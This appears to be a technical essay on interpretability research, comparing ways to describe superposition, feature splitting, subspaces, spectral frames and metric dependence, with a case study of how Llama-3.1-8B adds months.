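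We can therefore describe superposition as overlap between subspaces once we have decided what the features are. Overlap alone isn't enough to describe splitting, which also depends on the dictionary's width and objective and on which features occur together.

### Do split latents at least share a span?

One could accept all this and still argue that researchers should study the span of the latents from a split, meaning all the vectors we can build by scaling and adding them, instead of the individual latents. This argument has some merit because the span can stay the same when the latents change. The 24 latents on the circle span the same plane as three would. Absorption replaces w_2 with a mixture of w_1 and w_2, which leaves the plane spanned by the two latents unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that dictionaries from different runs can be equally valid if they describe the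 same geometry in different ways.

A split can change the span, however. One latent for two similar fine features spans a line, and the two latents that replace it span a plane. Comparing the spans could be a useful test of whether the split adds information. If the narrow latents add no dimensions to what the smaller dictionary already spanned nearby, they probably represent the same information in a different way. If they add dimensions that affect the output, the smaller dictionary left something out.

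In real dictionaries, the evidence for small shared spans is fairly modest. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped latents with similar decoder directions and counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in each group. The median group had 2.18 times as many latents as components in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral 7B. But even orthogonal directions would give a ratio of about 1.25 to 1.5, since 80% of the variance never requires all the dimensions, and the ratio for Mistral is not far above that.

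Replacing latents with subspaces doesn't eliminate splitting either. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested a design that, like SASA, activates whole blocks of directions. The test used synthetic 128-dimensional activations generated from 128 known features, half of them lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, with four features active at a time. The blocks recovered the features with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. Grouping the autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to as much as 0.65.

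Some features split across two blocks even when the features were independent and there were exactly as many blocks as features. When the featurizer selected eight blocks per input instead of four, every feature split. The two blocks usually captured different, nearly orthogonal parts of the feature's subspace. Measuring the overlap between blocks would therefore miss this kind of splitting, and measuring the overlap between latents would give a false positive for the circle.

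Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs during training. The two blocks in each pair first became somewhat similar, as both learned the feature's main directions of variation, and then moved apart. They do not fully understand why. Their remedy makes overlapping blocks compete, so that only one can be active on a given input. It raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90 in their hardest setting, where the features were correlated.

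Even a perfectly recovered span would not give us a basis. For any rotation Q of the coordinates inside a subspace,

$$V_i z_i = (V_i Q)(Q^\top z_i),$$

so the model fits equally well in every basis. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that a learned subspace doesn't come with interpretable coordinates. This matters because the network may or may not have a preferred basis. If later neurons detect seven particular directions in the plane of weekdays, those directions are part of how the network works. If later layers only rotate the plane to add days, no pair of axes is special. The span is the same either way.

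Engels and colleagues considered a definition that would address this directly, but did not adopt it because it needs a specific set of prompts. Under this definition, a subspace is reducible if we can divide it into two perpendicular parts, run the rest of the model on each part separately, add the outputs and get the same answer as before. If no division gives the same answer, the model combines the parts in a way we can't describe as two separate features. This tests how the network uses the subspace, whereas the principal angles only describe its position.

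### Why the dimension of a subspace needs a limit

A subspace description can also fit the activations while giving no information about the network. If it has a single feature with r = m and V is the identity matrix, it reconstructs every activation exactly, with no overlap and nothing to split.

Less extreme groupings can hide interference in the same way. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. As five one-dimensional features, they have a total squared overlap of 3.5. If we instead count the hand gesture as one two-dimensional feature and the coin as one one-dimensional feature, the activations stay the same, but R equals m and the overlap is zero, so there is no longer any superposition.

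Ivanov and colleagues think the grouping reflects something real. They distinguish structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related, from incidental interference, where unrelated features share one because room is limited. Engels and colleagues' definition would probably count the three gestures as separate features, since it treats mutually exclusive options at the corners of a triangle as a mixture of simpler features. The two approaches would then disagree about whether this layer has superposition.

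Ivanov and colleagues propose finding such groups from the eigenvalues of WW^T, where the columns of W are the feature directions. In their example, the eigenvalue is 1.5 in the plane of gestures and 2 along the coin's axis, which separates the two groups. But when a set of directions or subspaces meets the overlap bound, all the eigenvalues are equal. For the three planes in four dimensions, they are all 1.5, so the eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish the planes.

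Penalizing dimension is one way to rule out oversized subspaces, but current penalties work only partly. With SASA's penalty, the groups that matched one-dimensional features in artificial data used about 4.2 dimensions on average, down from 7.1 without it. The groups for eight-dimensional features still used 7.9, as they should. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that three-dimensional blocks sometimes merged up to three separate one-dimensional features. When they mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, none of their four selection rules assigned features to blocks of the right size. The best assignment would have had a lower loss, but training did not reach it.

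The other way is a causal test, such as the one Engels and colleagues describe. They count a subspace as representing something if replacing the activation's component in that subspace with the component from another prompt (patching) always gives the other prompt's answer. The whole activation space passes trivially, so they also require that no subspace of lower dimension passes. Claiming that each of the three planes holds one two-dimensional feature would require evidence that patching the plane gives the other prompt's answer, that patching any single line within it does not, and that the effects of patching two perpendicular lines don't simply add up.

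## Choosing between the competing vocabularies

Besides subspaces, researchers describe what an activation represents in terms of polysemantic neurons, directions in superposition, frames, population codes and eigenvalues. These vocabularies have different units and require different measurements. A language model's representation of the months is a good case for comparing them because researchers have studied it in several of these ways.

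### How Llama-3.1-8B adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions like "What month is six months after August?" At the last token of the question, the MLP in layer 18 adds 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The model does this even though the month names form a circle in its activations, so we might expect it to move six steps around the circle instead.

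The evidence comes from patching. When the researchers copied part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied part of the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. A circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

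The model represents the sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5 and 10, among others. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, compute this sum. They fall into separate groups for cycles of different lengths, and the model also uses them for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

### Neurons, directions and frames

The vocabulary of polysemantic neurons describes one neuron at a time, by listing what it responds to. The 28 addition neurons each have a fairly simple job, but they would probably look polysemantic on such a list because they respond to questions about August, Friday and 13:00. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept in its own right, so whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which concepts people have words for.

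This vocabulary predicts side effects. For example, disabling an addition neuron to change the model's answers about months should also affect its arithmetic. But the vocabulary can't describe the circle of months in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Using it requires a record of each neuron's inputs and outputs, with random directions for comparison. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

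If we describe the months as directions in superposition, we have twelve units, each a direction with a single number attached. We can then predict interference. In the word autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained, for example, the months' contributions to the reading for "Christmas" cancel if all twelve are present. The calendar order appears only as a pattern in the 66 pairwise overlaps, and this vocabulary gives us no way to distinguish an order that the network uses from one that merely comes from the text. To measure the representation, we estimate the directions and compute a recovery score for a stated decoder.

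Frame theory and compressed sensing treat the twelve directions as one set and let us determine which combinations of months a decoder can recover. Suppose the directions are unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle. A decoder can identify any single month. But January and July cancel, and so do February and August, so either pair gives the same activation as no month. This vocabulary's strength is predicting such limits, which requires measuring how much the directions overlap and how many features are active together. It doesn't cover what the months mean or what later layers do with them.

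### Two senses of "distributed representation"

Neuroscientists might call the representation of the months a distributed or population code, in which the unit is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues distinguish two senses of "distributed" with an example of four shapes in four colours. A local code has one neuron for each of the 16 coloured shapes. A distributed code can use fewer neurons, either by representing shape and colour independently or by giving each coloured shape its own pattern of active and inactive neurons.

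| Code | Neurons | Active for a red triangle | A red triangle and a blue square together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The "red triangle" neuron | Two neurons, no confusion |
| Independent parts | 8 | "Red" and "triangle" | Looks the same as a red square and a blue triangle |
| More items than neurons | 4 | A pattern such as 0110 | Looks like a single item, since every pattern already stands for one |

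*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition, the use of independent parts, from superposition, the use of more items than neurons, and explains why the two compete. If each of m neurons is either on or off, there are 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the neurons can represent 2^m items. Sparse features fall in between, because most combinations never occur and the patterns they would have needed are free for other uses.

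The two senses also differ in what a linear probe can read. A probe can easily find "red" in the eight-neuron code, but usually no linear probe can separate the red items from the rest in a four-neuron code with arbitrarily assigned patterns. A code can also use every neuron on every input without superposition if it is only a rotation of a code with one feature per neuron.

Llama's representation of 14 is distributed in the sense of composition. The cycle of length 2 shows that the sum is even, and the cycle of length 5 shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Together, they determine the last digit.

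Researchers who study population codes usually measure how many dimensions the activity spans across conditions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, in which neurons that mix task variables nonlinearly increased this number and let a linear classifier distinguish more combinations of the variables. In a model by Orhan and Ma (2015), however, mixing made the separate variables harder to recover. The vocabulary is therefore useful for predicting which task is easy, but calling the months a population code doesn't establish how many features there are or whether they overlap.

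### Subspaces and manifolds

The subspace vocabulary describes the months as a plane, or as a circle (a one-dimensional manifold) within it. If this description is right, replacing the activation's component in that subspace should change the month and little else. Feucht and colleagues used training to find such a subspace, with eight dimensions. Swapping the component in it just before the layer 18 MLP transferred the starting month from one question to another more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which is good evidence that the MLP had used the month. Eight was the largest number of dimensions they tried for months, so this doesn't measure the subspace's true dimension.

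The shape of a subspace does not determine the computation. For example, months can lie on a circle, which suggests rotation, even though the model computes the answer by addition. Only interventions at the layer and token where the answer forms revealed the addition. Finding a plane also does not identify the features in it. Testing a subspace description therefore requires patching, repeated for smaller subspaces and at different layers.

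### What the eigenvalues add

Ivanov and colleagues propose describing the whole arrangement of features at once. Their main tool is the frame operator, the m × m matrix

$$F = WW^\top = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top$$

where the columns of W are the feature directions. An eigenspace of F is a line, plane or larger subspace in which F multiplies every vector by the same number, its eigenvalue λ. For a vector of length 1 in that eigenspace, λ is the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, so the eigenvalue measures how crowded the eigenspace is.

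For twelve months with directions of length 1, three possible arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Eigenvalue | Share of a dimension per month, D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even circle | 2 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Six opposite pairs at right angles | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| All at right angles | 12 | 1 | 1 |

A feature is spectrally localized if its direction lies in a single eigenspace. Features in different eigenspaces are at right angles and can't interfere. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the dimensionalities D_i add up to m, the most they can, then every feature is localized. For the proof, let p_ie be the share of w_i's squared length that lies in eigenspace e. Then

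$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_e p_{ie}\lambda_e} \;\leq\; \lVert w_i\rVert^2 \sum_e \frac{p_{ie}}{\lambda_e} = \ell_i$$

because the average of some reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average. The two sides are equal only if the feature has a single eigenvalue. The ℓ_i always add up to m if the features span the layer, so if the D_i do too, every D_i must equal its ℓ_i. It also follows that the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame, which explains why the toy models produce separate regular shapes.

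The D_i added up to almost m in 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, though the sum fell slightly further short when features were very rare. Nobody has checked this in a language model, where the feature directions are unknown. One can calculate F from any weight matrix, but the eigenspaces of F then describe the matrix's columns, which may not be features.

When eigenvalues are equal, the eigenspaces of F may not separate distinct groups of features, as with the three planes in four dimensions. Suppose a layer also had the twelve signs of the zodiac evenly spaced around a circle, in a plane at right angles to the plane of the months. F would then have one four-dimensional eigenspace with eigenvalue 6, although the pairwise overlaps would still show two groups.

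*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) removed every co-occurrence between two months from the counts used to build word embeddings. The months still formed a circle at some embedding sizes, because seasonal words link each month to its neighbours. Checking only how often months occur together could therefore miss the cause of the circle.

### Incidental and structural interference

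Ivanov and colleagues want to undo incidental interference between unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which could share dimensions because they hardly ever occur together. But they want to keep structural interference between related features, such as the days of the week, which might share a subspace because the model needs to represent their order.

The distinction is useful, but it combines the claim that the features are related in the data with the claim that the network uses the relation, and one can be true without the other. The months are clearly related in the data, but it is less clear whether the model needs their circular arrangement. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders produced a circle although they only had to reconstruct words, and Llama answers questions about months without rotating around its circle, though it could still use the circle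 for something else. Since the overlaps could be the same whichever of these claims hold, anyone who calls interference structural should test the two claims separately.

### The vocabularies compared

| Vocabulary | Unit | What it predicts | What it can't express | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Neuron | Side effects of changing a neuron | Structure in the residual stream | Inputs and outputs of each neuron |
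| Directions in superposition | Direction with one value | Interference between features | Whether the network uses their order | Directions and recovery by a stated decoder |
| Frames and compressed sensing | Whole set of directions | Which combinations are recoverable | Meaning and use | Overlaps and number of active features |
| Population codes | Pattern across neurons | Which distinctions are easy to read | Number of features and their overlap | Dimension of activity across conditions |
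| Subspaces and manifolds | Subspace, or a shape in it | Joint effect of patching | Which features it contains | Patching, including smaller subspaces |
| Spectral description | Eigenspace | Which groups can't interfere | Groups with equal eigenvalues | Eigenvalues of F and each feature's share in them |

### Why overlap needs a stated metric

Overlaps, principal angles and eigenvalues all depend on how we measure angles. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that a network doesn't always fix this. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix A. For any invertible matrix D,

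$$A h = (A D^{-1})(D h)$$

so we can replace h with Dh and A with AD⁻¹ without changing the function. This freedom to change coordinates is called gauge freedom, a term from physics.

For example, let the direction for January be (1, 0) and the direction for July be (0, 1), and let D add the second coordinate to the first:

| | Direction before | Direction after | Readout before | Readout after |
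|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| July | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each readout still gives 1 for its own month and 0 for the other, but the angle between the two directions has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees, and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.71. The new dot products equal u^T G v, where u and v are the old vectors and G = D^T D is the metric. A claim that two features overlap is therefore incomplete without a stated metric, even if that metric is the ordinary dot product in the model's own coordinates.

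Cain tested such a change on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of each activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed in the top ten. Researchers sometimes whiten activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. This is a reasonable way to choose a metric, but other metrics are possible.

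The spectral description has the same problem. In Ivanov and colleagues' example of hand gestures and coin tosses, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 2. If we shrink the coin's axis to 0.87 of its length and adjust the next layer to compensate, both eigenvalues become 1.5 and the two eigenspaces merge.

Several quantities don't depend on the metric. They include the number of dimensions that a set of features spans, the product of a readout and a feature direction, and the best R² that any linear decoder can reach. The ℓ_i from the localization proof also stay the same. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Fred Zhang describes them as leverage scores, defined by

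$$\ell_i = \max_x \frac{(w_i\cdot x)^2}{\sum_j (w_j\cdot x)^2}$$

The leverage score of feature i is the largest share of the total squared reading that the feature can have in any readout direction x. Changing coordinates only relabels the readout directions, so the maximum stays the same. January and July have leverage scores of 1 both before and after the change, but D_i for January falls from 1 to 1/2. The leverage score is therefore a good alternative to D_i when nobody can justify a particular metric.

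### When the architecture restricts the freedom

Cain's argument allows any invertible D because only a linear map follows the activation. In a transformer's residual stream, a normalization step comes before the linear map. The common version, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its root-mean-square size. Rotating the activation doesn't change that size, but stretching it along one axis does, so D can be a rotation but not a general stretch. As *ARO* (2026) explains, the embeddings, every layer and the output head must share the same rotation.

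RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move these gains into the next weight matrix, which restores the freedom to rotate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so we must first rewrite it as an RMSNorm. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if we leave the gains in place and they differ enough between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

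All these changes preserve angles, so the ordinary dot product is a natural metric for the residual stream. But not every angle is necessarily meaningful, because later layers respond to the product of their readouts and the feature directions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that the stream can be embedded in a wider one without changing the model's function. This lowers the number of features per nominal dimension but leaves every overlap the same, so we should count only the dimensions that the activations use.

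We can't apply general rotations to an MLP's hidden layer without changing what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. With ReLU, we can still multiply a neuron's activation by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. This rescaling can change the angle between two features that are spread over several neurons.

### Which description to use

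The best unit for interpreting MLP neurons is the neuron itself, described by both what activates it and what it writes to the residual stream. The earlier neuron studies suggest this works fairly well. The test inputs should cover different tasks, since someone who looked only at calendar questions would probably label the 28 addition neurons as calendar neurons. A claim about superposition needs further evidence about directions.

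For probing, a direction and a stated decoder are usually enough. But a successful probe doesn't show that the concept is a separate feature. A linear probe can detect "red" in Olah's local code by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though that code has no separate "red" feature. The cosine between a probe and a feature direction can also mislead, because a change of coordinates transforms the two differently. In the example above, January's readout and direction had a cosine of 1 before the change and 0.71 after it.

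Researchers should train the dictionaries they compare in the same coordinates, since rescaling the activations changes which errors add most to the loss. Cosines are suitable for matching single latents, and spans for matching groups. The result also depends on the rule for selecting latents. To compare month representations, Dalili and Mahdavi selected latents or groups that fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on less than 1% of background tokens. A latent for an unusual use of "May" could easily miss the 20% cut-off.

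A wider dictionary still can't separate everything. Zhang and colleagues proved that ReLU latents can only pick out convex regions, even when several must fire together. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, any latent that fires on all of them also fires at the centre, where there is no month.

Virtual weights are a better guide than angles for tracing circuits, but some of them are interference weights. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one prompt. An attribution graph is therefore a sensible choice for a claim about one prompt, but a claim about the model in general needs the tests of effectiveness and helpfulness described earlier.

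For cyclic or continuous variables, a subspace is the natural starting point, but researchers should look for more than the obvious cycle. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such interventions generally worked, but the researchers had to make the steered components ten times their usual size, so later layers probably also rely on other information.
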